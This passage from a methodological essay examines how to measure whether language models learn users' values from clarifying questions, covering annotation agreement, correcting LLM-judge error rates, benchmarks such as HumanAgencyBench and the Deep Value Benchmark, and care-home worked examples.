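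Zeng and Nakano do not report which classes the annotators confused. Another difficulty is that the annotators put 294 of the 485 questions about change in their chatbot's conversations (61%) in the two classes for questions that fit nowhere else. Only 12 went in "need", the class whose example comes closest to a value question. Some of the 294 may have been about values too, but we can't tell from the labels.

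Zaitsev reports on a scheme with eight main classes, including preferences, characteristics, routine activities, and goals and plans. The two annotators' kappa averaged 0.655 across the seven judgements they made about each statement, such as its main class and whether it was about the past. Zaitsev attributes their disagreements over the main class to overlapping meanings.

A program that Zaitsev trained on the labels classified "I love living on Earth" and "I like learning new languages" as preferences, probably because of the verbs. The reference label for both was "characteristics". But the written instructions list "love" and "like" as signs of a preference, so arguably the program's labels fit the rule and the human annotator made an exception.

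Values have no class in this scheme, and annotators can easily discard them. The reference label for "I don't mind paying extra for farm fresh eggs" is "no fact", meaning that it contains no personal information worth keeping. Yet the speaker is willing to trade a little money for something else, perhaps taste or the welfare of hens. That may reveal more about the speaker's values than a liking for Italian food, which the scheme keeps.

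The kappa of 0.657 between Zaitsev, the first annotator, and three models is probably too high. Zaitsev saw labels proposed by language models before choosing the final ones, and people tend to accept a reasonable suggestion. The comparison with the second annotator is a better guide, since that person labelled the statements independently.

These kappas show that trained people can sort questions and personal statements with moderate to substantial agreement. None of them measures agreement on telling preferences from values, which may well be harder.

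### Language models as annotators

A language model can label questions much faster than a research team can. Anthropic, for example, had Claude sort the reasons why Claude Code stops. The labels still need checking against human ones. In *Reliable Annotations with Less Effort*, Tavakoli and Zamani (2025) had four models rate clarifying questions from a search engine for qualities such as coverage and variety, then compared the ratings with the majority view of three paid online workers. The highest agreement any model reached was a weighted kappa of 0.38, a measure that penalises near misses less than large errors. The models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3, are now old, and rating a question's quality is a different task from identifying its target, so the result is a reason to test a current model rather than rule it out.

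Tavakoli and Zamani then sent labels for human review when the models reported low confidence or their confidence varied widely. This saved 24–45% of the human work, and agreement rose to between 0.76 and 0.85. But the "review" replaced each doubtful label with the existing human label, which was also used for scoring, so more than half of the labels were bound to be scored as correct. The procedure may still be a sensible way to divide the work, but these scores are weak evidence of how accurate the unreviewed labels are.

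Misleading wording is especially likely to cause labeling errors. "Would you like to share your order number?" is grammatically a question about what the customer would like, so a model might label it a preference question or a permission question. But the agent wants the number, which is a user-held fact. The errors with "love" and "like" suggest this is a realistic risk. A model could make the opposite mistake with the clinician's question about whether a patient had ever spoken about their wishes. It is worded as a question about a past conversation, but the clinician wants to know what the patient said.

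In both cases, the annotator may find it helpful to imagine a bare "yes" as the reply. If the person asking would still be waiting for something, the annotator should label that.

| Question | Is a bare "yes" enough? | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Would you like to share your order number? | No, the agent needs the number | User-held fact |
| Would you like a ground-floor room for him? | Yes | Preference |
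| Would you like me to phone the home? | Yes | Permission |
| Would you like to tell me what matters most to him? | No, the model needs to hear what it is | Value |

All four questions begin with the same three words, so a set like this can show whether a model labels questions by their wording or by their target.

To validate a model annotator, researchers need people to label a sample before seeing the model's labels. They should use one part of the sample to improve the instructions and another to measure the model's errors. The model may be good enough if it agrees with one person as often as a second person does. Repeating the test with reworded instructions also helps, because Tavakoli and Zamani found the models highly sensitive to the prompt.

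The sample must contain enough value questions. If they make up 2% of a model's questions, a random sample of 300 will contain about six. Zaitsev's rarest class, relationships, had about eight test examples in each run. The program's average F1 for that class was 50%, with a standard deviation of 14.5 points between runs. Researchers can add likely value questions from elsewhere in the data and report precision and recall for value questions. They should also keep a random sample, because the additions would inflate the measured share. They will also need the error rates to correct that share.

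Automatic labels can produce unstable totals even when the labeling program performs well on average. Zaitsev trained the same program five times, changing only the random starting point and how the data were divided. When applied to 55,795 statements from a collection of long chats, the five versions produced estimates of the invalid share that ranged from 21% to 40%. A researcher who trained only one version would not have seen this variation.

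### Recording content, holder and effect separately

The following procedure combines these practices with the distinctions between targets, and it has not been tested. It gives each question three labels instead of one.

1. Split the model's message into questions with one target each. Show annotators the conversation up to the question and hide the reply.
2. Label the **content**, meaning what a full answer would settle: a fact, a task parameter, a preference, a value, permission, or a mixture of facts and values. Use the bare "yes" check for indirect wording.
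3. Label the **holder** of the answer: the user, a source that the model can consult, another person, or nobody yet.
4. Label the **expected effect** of the answer on the estimate of a named person's values. Choose "none" if no likely answer would change the estimate noticeably, "some" if an answer could change it but might easily have another explanation, and "strong" if nearly any answer would change it.
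5. Have two people label every question in the test sample independently. Calculate kappa for each of the three labels, then have a third person settle the disagreements.

If researchers also want to measure what the model learned, annotators can then read the reply and record its actual effect in a separate column. They should leave the first three labels as they are.

For the search for a care home, the labels might be as follows.

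| Question | Content | Holder | Expected effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a vacancy? | Fact | The home, by phone or website | None |
| Can he climb stairs? | Fact | The daughter | None |
| What is the monthly budget? | Task parameter | The daughter | Some, on her priorities |
| Ground floor or upper floor? | Preference | The daughter or her father | Some, on his values |
| If he cannot have both, does company or independence matter more to him? | Value | Her father, though she may know | Strong, or some if she is guessing |
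| Shall I phone them now? | Permission | The daughter | Some, mainly if she refuses |

Only one question has "value" as its content, but four are value-relevant, meaning they could change the estimate of somebody's values. Three of these are only weakly relevant. In the table, the budget is evidence about the daughter, while the choice of floor is mainly evidence about her father, so counting both as learning "the user's values" would combine the values of two people.

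Once the daughter has said that her father's savings are tight, the budget question's expected effect changes from "some" to "none", but its content and holder stay the same.

Annotators will need examples to apply the three levels consistently, and the earlier calculations can provide them. The choice between a table and a list would be "none", the questions about the card club and the budget would be "some", and the direct question about company and independence would be "strong" if the daughter knows the answer.

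Annotators will probably agree least on the expected effect, because they have to imagine how a stranger might answer and why. They may also differ in how much they read into a refusal to let the model make a phone call. If kappa for that label is poor, the researchers can discard the label and still use the ones for content and holder.

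## How mixed categories overstate value learning

Separate labels for content, holder and effect help only if the researcher also reports the results for each separately. Otherwise, a reader who sees a high score for asking clarifying questions may conclude that the model is good at finding out what people value.

Psychologists have long faced the same problem with tests of intelligence and personality. A construct is what they want to measure but can't observe directly, and construct validity is the degree to which a test score supports claims about it. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks with the help of 29 experts. It found that 78.2% of the benchmark papers defined what they were measuring, although nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53.4% gave evidence that the benchmark measured it, and 16.0% used uncertainty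 estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

Scores can also differ for reasons unrelated to what a test is meant to measure, which test designers call construct-irrelevant variance. If a maths exam uses wordy problems, some pupils will lose marks because they read slowly. Similarly, if a researcher counts clarifying questions to measure interest in values, requests for dates and order numbers raise the count for reasons unrelated to that interest.

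A model's questions can show how much it seeks information about values. This is easy to confuse with how much it learns about them, which depends on the answers and on what the model does with them.

### More questions, fewer about values

Suppose two models each help the same 100 families to find a care home.

| | Questions asked | Questions about values | Value-question share |
|---|---|---|---|
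| Model A | 200 | 20 | 10% |
| Model B | 60 | 30 | 50% |

Model A asks more than three times as many questions as Model B, a lead of 140. That lead comes entirely from questions about other things, of which A asks 150 more, while it asks 10 fewer about values. A researcher who used the total to measure interest in values would therefore rank the models in the wrong order.

The share can mislead too. A third model that asked only four questions, three of them about values, would have a share of 75% but would have asked at least 97 of the families nothing about their values. Model B could raise its own share from 50% to 60% by dropping ten factual questions, even if the families needed those questions asked.

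HumanAgencyBench, the test of six behaviours that support human agency, gives one score for asking clarifying questions. The 500 queries behind that score lack different kinds of information. One user is travelling on $100 a day and wants authentic local food in "a new city" but doesn't name the city. Another has $500 to spend and an active leak in the living room. A third is thinking of quitting a job of seven years because the commute has grown to more than 90 minutes each way.

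The traveller left out a fact, and the person with the leak probably needs to say where the water is coming from. Only the question about the job clearly leaves room to ask about values, such as how the user weighs time at home against security. Even there, a model could reasonably ask first about facts such as savings or remote work.

The scoring does not record these differences. A reply with no clarifying question scores zero. Suppose 50 of the 500 queries depended on the user's priorities, and a model asked a clear but purely factual question in each of them. It would lose only four points each time for missing the most critical unknown. If it asked an ideal question in the other 450, it would lose 200 of the 5,000 available points and score 96% without asking about anyone's values. The highest actual score was 81.4%, for OpenAI's GPT-5 with extended thinking.

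Sturgeon and colleagues describe this behaviour as a way to get missing information and keep the model's actions in line with what the user intends. They don't claim that its score measures interest in values. Another of their six behaviours is more closely related to values. In its tests, the user states an unusual value, such as buying only hexagonal furniture whatever it costs, and the model loses points for steering the user away from it.

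In the published scores for 25 models, the correlation between asking clarifying questions and respecting users' stated values is almost exactly zero. The October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 66.9% for asking and 14.5% for respecting stated values, while Llama 4 Scout scored 5.7% and 66.9%. If asking were a good sign of general concern for users' values, models that did well on one behaviour should tend to do well on the other. Respecting a stated value is different from finding out an unstated one, so this is not a direct test of the asking score, but it is a good reason not to treat that score as a measure of general concern for values.

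### When the labels are wrong

A separate count of value questions can still be far too high if a language model labels the questions. Suppose a model asks 1,000 questions, 100 about values and 900 about facts, and the labelling model is right 90% of the time on each kind. It would correctly label 90 of the value questions, but it would also mislabel 90 of the fact questions as value questions, so the count would be 180 instead of 100.

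| | Judge: value | Judge: not value | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Really about values** | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| **Really about something else** | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| **Total** | 180 | 820 | 1,000 |

The judge labels 180 questions as value questions, and half of them are about something else. The errors don't cancel out, because 10% of the large class is many more questions than 10% of the small one. The overcount grows as value questions get rarer. If only 20 of the 1,000 were about values, the same judge would label 116 as value questions.

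Labelling error can again make Model A appear to ask more value questions than Model B when it asks fewer. The judge would correctly label 18 of A's 20 value questions but also mislabel 18 of A's other 180 questions as value questions, for a total of 36. For B, it would correctly label 27 of 30 and mislabel only 3 others, for a total of 30.

A researcher can correct the total if the judge's error rates are known. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out the derivation. Let θ be the true share of value questions and p the share that the judge reports. The judge's sensitivity, q₁, is the proportion of real value questions that it labels as such. Its specificity, q₀, is the proportion of other questions that it correctly leaves out. The reported share combines correct finds and false alarms:

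p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ)

Collecting the terms in θ gives

p = (q₀ + q₁ − 1)θ + (1 − q₀)

and solving for θ gives

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

With the figures above, θ = (0.18 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.08 / 0.80 = 0.10, which is the true 10%. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978. It corrects the overall percentage but not the individual labels, so a researcher still can't tell which 90 of the 180 questions the judge mislabeled.

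Researchers have to estimate the error rates from a calibration set, a sample that people have also labelled. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) adds a confidence interval for the corrected figure and a method for deciding which labels to collect. The interval matters because small errors in estimated specificity can change the corrected share a lot. If the calibration set contained 100 questions that were not about values, the estimate of specificity could easily fall anywhere from about 0.84 to 0.96. With sensitivity held at 0.90, the corrected share would range from about 3% to 16%.

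Very small calibration sets can give impossible results. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used the correction when checking whether recommended items existed in a catalogue. For one catalogue, the specificity estimate was based on three labelled items, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) had firmer estimates, based on 70 examples of one class and 94 of the other. It set the corrected rate to zero whenever the judge reported fewer positives than its false alarms alone would produce. To get a confidence interval, it recalculated the result 10,000 times, varying both the sample of papers and the judge's error rates.

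*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that a poor judge also makes the result unstable. If the judge is right only 60% of the time in each class, the denominator is 0.2, which multiplies any sampling error in the reported share by five.

The same paper warns that using one calibration for several models assumes the judge makes the same errors on all of them. That assumption could easily be false for question targets. Suppose Model A often asks for order numbers with "Would you like to share...?", and the judge mistakes some of these for questions about what the person wants. If the judge's specificity on A's questions is 0.80 instead of the usual 0.90, it will report a value share of 27%. Correcting with 0.90 gives 21%, about twice the true share. The researcher should therefore calibrate the judge on each model separately.

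An alternative, PPI++, starts with the rate from the human labels and adjusts it using the judge. In its simplest form, it adds the judge's rate on all the questions minus its rate on the calibration set. If people label 9% of the calibration set, a random sample, as value questions, and the judge labels 17% of that set and 18% of all questions that way, the estimate is 9% + (18% − 17%) = 10%. The full method weights the adjustment by how much it improves the estimate. Because PPI++ doesn't divide by a measure of the judge's quality, a weak judge harms the estimate less.

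### Credit for the right answer

Researchers can also train or score a model on whether its questions lead to a better result. This favors useful questions over idle ones, but the result may depend entirely on facts or task parameters.

*When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) presents a training method called CIGAsk. In the paper's example, a user asks for a company's "operating loss carryforward amount" from a table with figures for 2018 and 2019. An untrained model asks for more context, the user repeats the request, and the model gives a wrong total. The trained model asks, "Which period are you asking about?" The user says 2019, and the model gives the right figure.

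The training gives the model three rewards.

1. At the end of the conversation, the model earns up to one point for how closely its answer matches the correct one.
2. For each clarifying question, a fixed copy of the model estimates the probability of the correct answer with and without the user's reply. The reward is 0.3 times the difference between the logarithms of the two probabilities, within set limits.
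3. The model gains 0.3 for asking at least once when the request is ambiguous. It loses 0.3 for not asking then, or for asking when the request is clear.

Suppose the reply "2019" raises the probability of the right figure from 0.4 to 0.9. The second reward is then 0.3 × ln(0.9 / 0.4) = 0.24. A question about why the user wants the figure, or what they hope to protect by checking it, would earn almost nothing unless the reply mentioned the year.

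The training worked well for its purpose. On 1,952 test questions about financial tables, the larger of two trained models scored 0.795 out of 1 for its answers. It asked for clarification on 87.3% of the ambiguous questions and 26.0% of the clear ones. When it was trained without the second reward, its score on questions where it had asked fell from 0.768 to 0.700. Without the third, it asked on only 17.1% of the ambiguous questions. The method also improved results on two other sets of questions, after separate training on each.

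These results are good evidence that the model learned to ask about missing details such as a year. But none of the rewards depends on anyone's values, and Li and colleagues make no claim about values. A reader who cited the score as evidence that the model learns what its users care about would be overstating the results.

The score for answers also depends on both how well the model asks and how well it reads. Before the reward training, the researchers trained the model to imitate example conversations. That alone raised its score from 0.312 to 0.581, more than half of the total improvement, although the model never asked a question at that stage.

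### Picking up the preference but missing the value

Even a model that asks about preferences and remembers every answer correctly may learn little about the values behind them. Suppose the daughter compares three pairs of homes, and the three she prefers are all small and all let residents go out without asking anyone. The model could conclude that she wants a small home, or that she wants her father to keep his freedom. Her choices fit both explanations, but the two lead to different predictions about a large home where residents can go out freely.

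*Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested which explanation models favour. In its example, a patient keeps choosing doctors who take time to explain the options, and all of them happen to be in family medicine. An assistant might learn to recommend doctors who explain things, or it might just recommend family doctors.

In the benchmark, a model sees a series of one user's choices between two AI tools. The tool the user picks always combines the same value with the same superficial feature. The model then predicts the user's choice in a new case where the value and the feature are separated.

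| | Option the user chose | Option the user rejected |
|---|---|---|
| **Example choices** | Avoids harm, uses formal language | Acts justly, uses informal language |

| | Option that keeps the value | Option that keeps the feature |
|---|---|---|
| **Test choice** | Avoids harm, uses informal language | Acts justly, uses formal language |

The main result is the proportion of test choices in which the model picks the option that keeps the value. A model that always followed the value would score 1, one that always followed the feature would score 0, and one that guessed would score about 0.5.

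The benchmark uses 11 values. Six are moral duties from the philosopher W. D. Ross, such as keeping faith and repairing past wrongs, and five are from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values, such as tradition and security. GPT-4o suggested pairs of superficial features, such as formal and informal forms of address. The researchers kept 20 pairs that people rated as shallow, fairly neutral and widely applicable. They set the choices in eight areas, including healthcare, finance and education, and gave each model up to 40 example choices before each test question.

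Across nine models and 104,725 answers, the average score was 0.30, and every model scored below chance. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored highest, at 0.40, while GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.23. Larger models did slightly worse overall than smaller ones from the same family. Adding examples made almost no difference. Models followed tradition 51% of the time and universalism 42%, and the rates were lowest for keeping faith and self-improvement.

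Models could score below chance without making errors, because the examples fit both explanations equally well. A user who really did prefer formal language would have made the same choices. The average of 0.30 therefore shows which explanation the models favoured, not that they overlooked evidence. A follow-up experiment is more informative because Ashkinaze and colleagues explicitly told the models to follow the deeper value, which removed the ambiguity about which prediction was correct. The average rose only to 0.33. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered it to 0.25, apparently because their reasoning often focused on the superficial features.

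The researchers also checked that people could recognise the values in the options. When told which value a user preferred, people predicted the intended choice in 91% of 200 trials. In another check, people matched options to their values and features with 98% accuracy. Models also did well when told which values the options expressed, so they seem to struggle with working out the value from the choices. The checks with people don't show how well they would do at that harder task.

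The design is deliberately a worst case, because in real life a value and a superficial feature rarely go together every time. The models date from April 2025 or earlier, so the rates may not apply to current ones. Still, the result is good evidence against assuming that a model has learned a value because it has learned the preference that the value produced. If the daughter answered 40 preference questions, a researcher could truthfully report that the model had recorded 40 preferences and still not know whether it would look for small homes or for freedom.

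One value question could distinguish between the two explanations for the daughter: "Would you choose a large home if he could come and go as he liked?" Few models seem likely to ask it without encouragement.

### Very few questions to count

Several studies have found that models rarely ask questions. In *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026) took real requests to a commercial assistant and removed information from them. For example, "Help me summarize this article into five bullet points focusing on the economic implications" became "Help me work on this article". Seven models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, asked a question in response to fewer than 11% of the altered requests. *Knowing but Not Showing* found that ten older models asked about no more than roughly 5% of ambiguous trivia questions, although most of them could recognise the ambiguity when told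 to look for it.

How often models ask questions depends heavily on the test. GPT-5 scored 77.9% for asking clarifying questions on HumanAgencyBench, so it must have asked in at least that share of the queries. But Sturgeon and colleagues had told the model that wrote those queries to make the missing information extremely obvious. In ordinary requests, it is usually less obvious what's missing.

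When models ask so rarely, the share of their questions that are about values is calculated from very few cases. Zhang and colleagues tested 250 requests at each of two levels of vagueness. GPT-5.4 asked questions in response to 4 requests (1.6%) at one level and 27 (10.8%) at the other. If it asked one question each time, relabelling one of the four questions would change the value share by 25 percentage points. Even if half of the questions the model tends to ask were about values, a set of four would include no value questions about one time in 16. If three of the 27 questions at the other level were about values, the share would be 11%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 4% to 28%.

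A researcher who wanted 100 questions from a model that asks in 1.6% of cases would need about 6,250 requests. If a tenth of those questions were about values, the researcher would have only ten to study.

Training a model to ask more often produces more questions to count, but it changes the behaviour under study. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B to ask questions that recover the removed information, and it asked on 88.4% of requests at one level of vagueness and 91.2% at the other. That information consisted of the user's goals and details such as "five bullet points", and the training rewarded each recovered item in the same way. The larger sample would therefore reflect what the researchers had taught the model to ask about, which was mostly the task.

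### Does strict separation hide learning?

A model can learn about a person's values without asking a value question. The question about the father's card club, for example, had an information gain of 0.28 bits. Counting only value questions therefore makes the opposite error of understating what the model learns.

Such answers could change the ranking of Models A and B again. Suppose each value question settles one evenly balanced priority, and so yields 1 bit, and every informative question comes up in a different family's search. Model B's 30 value questions then yield 30 bits, and Model A's 20 yield 20. If 50 of Model A's other questions were each as informative as the one about the card club, they would add 14 bits and put A ahead with 34. If only 30 were, A would have about 28 bits and B would stay ahead.

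So neither the number of value questions nor the total number of questions reliably measures learning. The total gives equal weight to a question about a card club and a request for a moving date, and it would put Model A ahead in both cases. To find out which model learned more, the researcher has to measure what the answers taught each model about values.

The calculation also assumes that the model draws the right conclusion from each answer. The Deep Value Benchmark gives a reason to doubt this, because its example choices contained evidence about values but the models mostly relied on something else. The model may learn only that the father likes cards, even when the answer could reveal a value to an attentive listener.

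### Better ways to measure it

The simplest improvement is to report results by category. Bean and colleagues recommend that researchers identify the parts of a composite ability and measure each one separately. For clarifying questions, this means publishing the number of conversations, the number of questions with each target, and the judge's error rates, with confidence intervals for small classes. Reporting how often each kind of information was missing also helps. If only 25 of the 100 families had left an important priority unstated, a model that asked 20 of those 25 about it would have done well, even if value questions were a small share of all the questions it asked.

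Reporting questions by category doesn't explain why a model asks them. The model may ask about values because the user's priorities are unclear, or because it asks everyone the same thing. A tester can distinguish these explanations with matched scenarios, writing one complete request and then several versions that each leave out one piece of information.

| Version | Information missing from the request | Target of the question needed |
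|---|---|---|
| 1 | Whether the father can climb stairs | User-held fact |
| 2 | The monthly budget | Task parameter |
| 3 | Whether the family wants the ground floor | Preference |
| 4 | Whether company or independence matters more to him | Value |
| 5 | Nothing | None |

The simulated user's hidden description should contain all four answers, so that a question about values gets as good a reply as one about the budget. The missing information should also affect which home is best, or a sensible model would have no reason to ask for it.

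A model that always asks about the budget would be right in only one of the five versions. A model that asks about values in 60% of trials with version 4 and 5% of trials with the others is responding to the gap, but if those rates are 60% and 55%, it is mostly asking out of habit.

Zhang and colleagues also tested complete versions of their requests, a control that is important but easy to leave out. When they prompted an untrained Qwen3.5-27B to ask more questions, it asked them on 38.4% and 47.2% of the vague requests, but also on 42.8% of the complete ones. Without the complete requests, the prompt would have seemed to make the model much better at noticing gaps. Their test removed goals and details rather than values, but a researcher could use the same design for values.

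CIGAsk compares a model's predictions with and without the user's reply. A researcher could use the same comparison to measure what a model learns about values alone. The model would predict the user's answers to separate questions about what matters to them, rather than the correct figure in a table. The user would answer these questions in advance, and the model would not see the answers.

In the care-home example, hearing about the card club raised the probability that the father puts company first from 0.5 to 0.8. If he does put company first, the reply scores log₂(0.8 / 0.5) = 0.68 bits. If he puts independence first, it scores log₂(0.2 / 0.5) = −1.32 bits, because it made the model more confident in the wrong answer. Over many families with the proportions in that example, the average is 0.28 bits. Replies about the moving date would average close to zero, however useful they were for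 the search.

This measure answers the objection to strict separation by giving factual questions credit when they reveal values. But it depends on how well the person's own answers reflect their values. If people make up their priorities as they respond, the model may only be learning to predict questionnaire answers. The researcher could repeat some of the questions a week later to see how stable the answers are.

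Testing the model on new decisions avoids relying only on what people say about themselves. After the interview about care homes, the model could predict what the same people would choose in an unrelated area, such as a holiday or a hospital. As in the Deep Value Benchmark, some choices should separate the value from features that went with it before. If the daughter's favourite homes were all small and gave residents freedom, the test should include a large hotel where guests come and go as they please and a small one with a fixed programme. She would have to choose as her father would or, better, he could choose for himself.

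Good predictions on such a test could still come from facts, such as the father's bad knees. The researcher can check for this by giving a second copy of the model only the facts from the interview, such as his health and savings, and comparing its predictions with the first copy's. If both predict his choices equally well, the researcher has no evidence that the first copy learned anything about his values beyond what those facts revealed.
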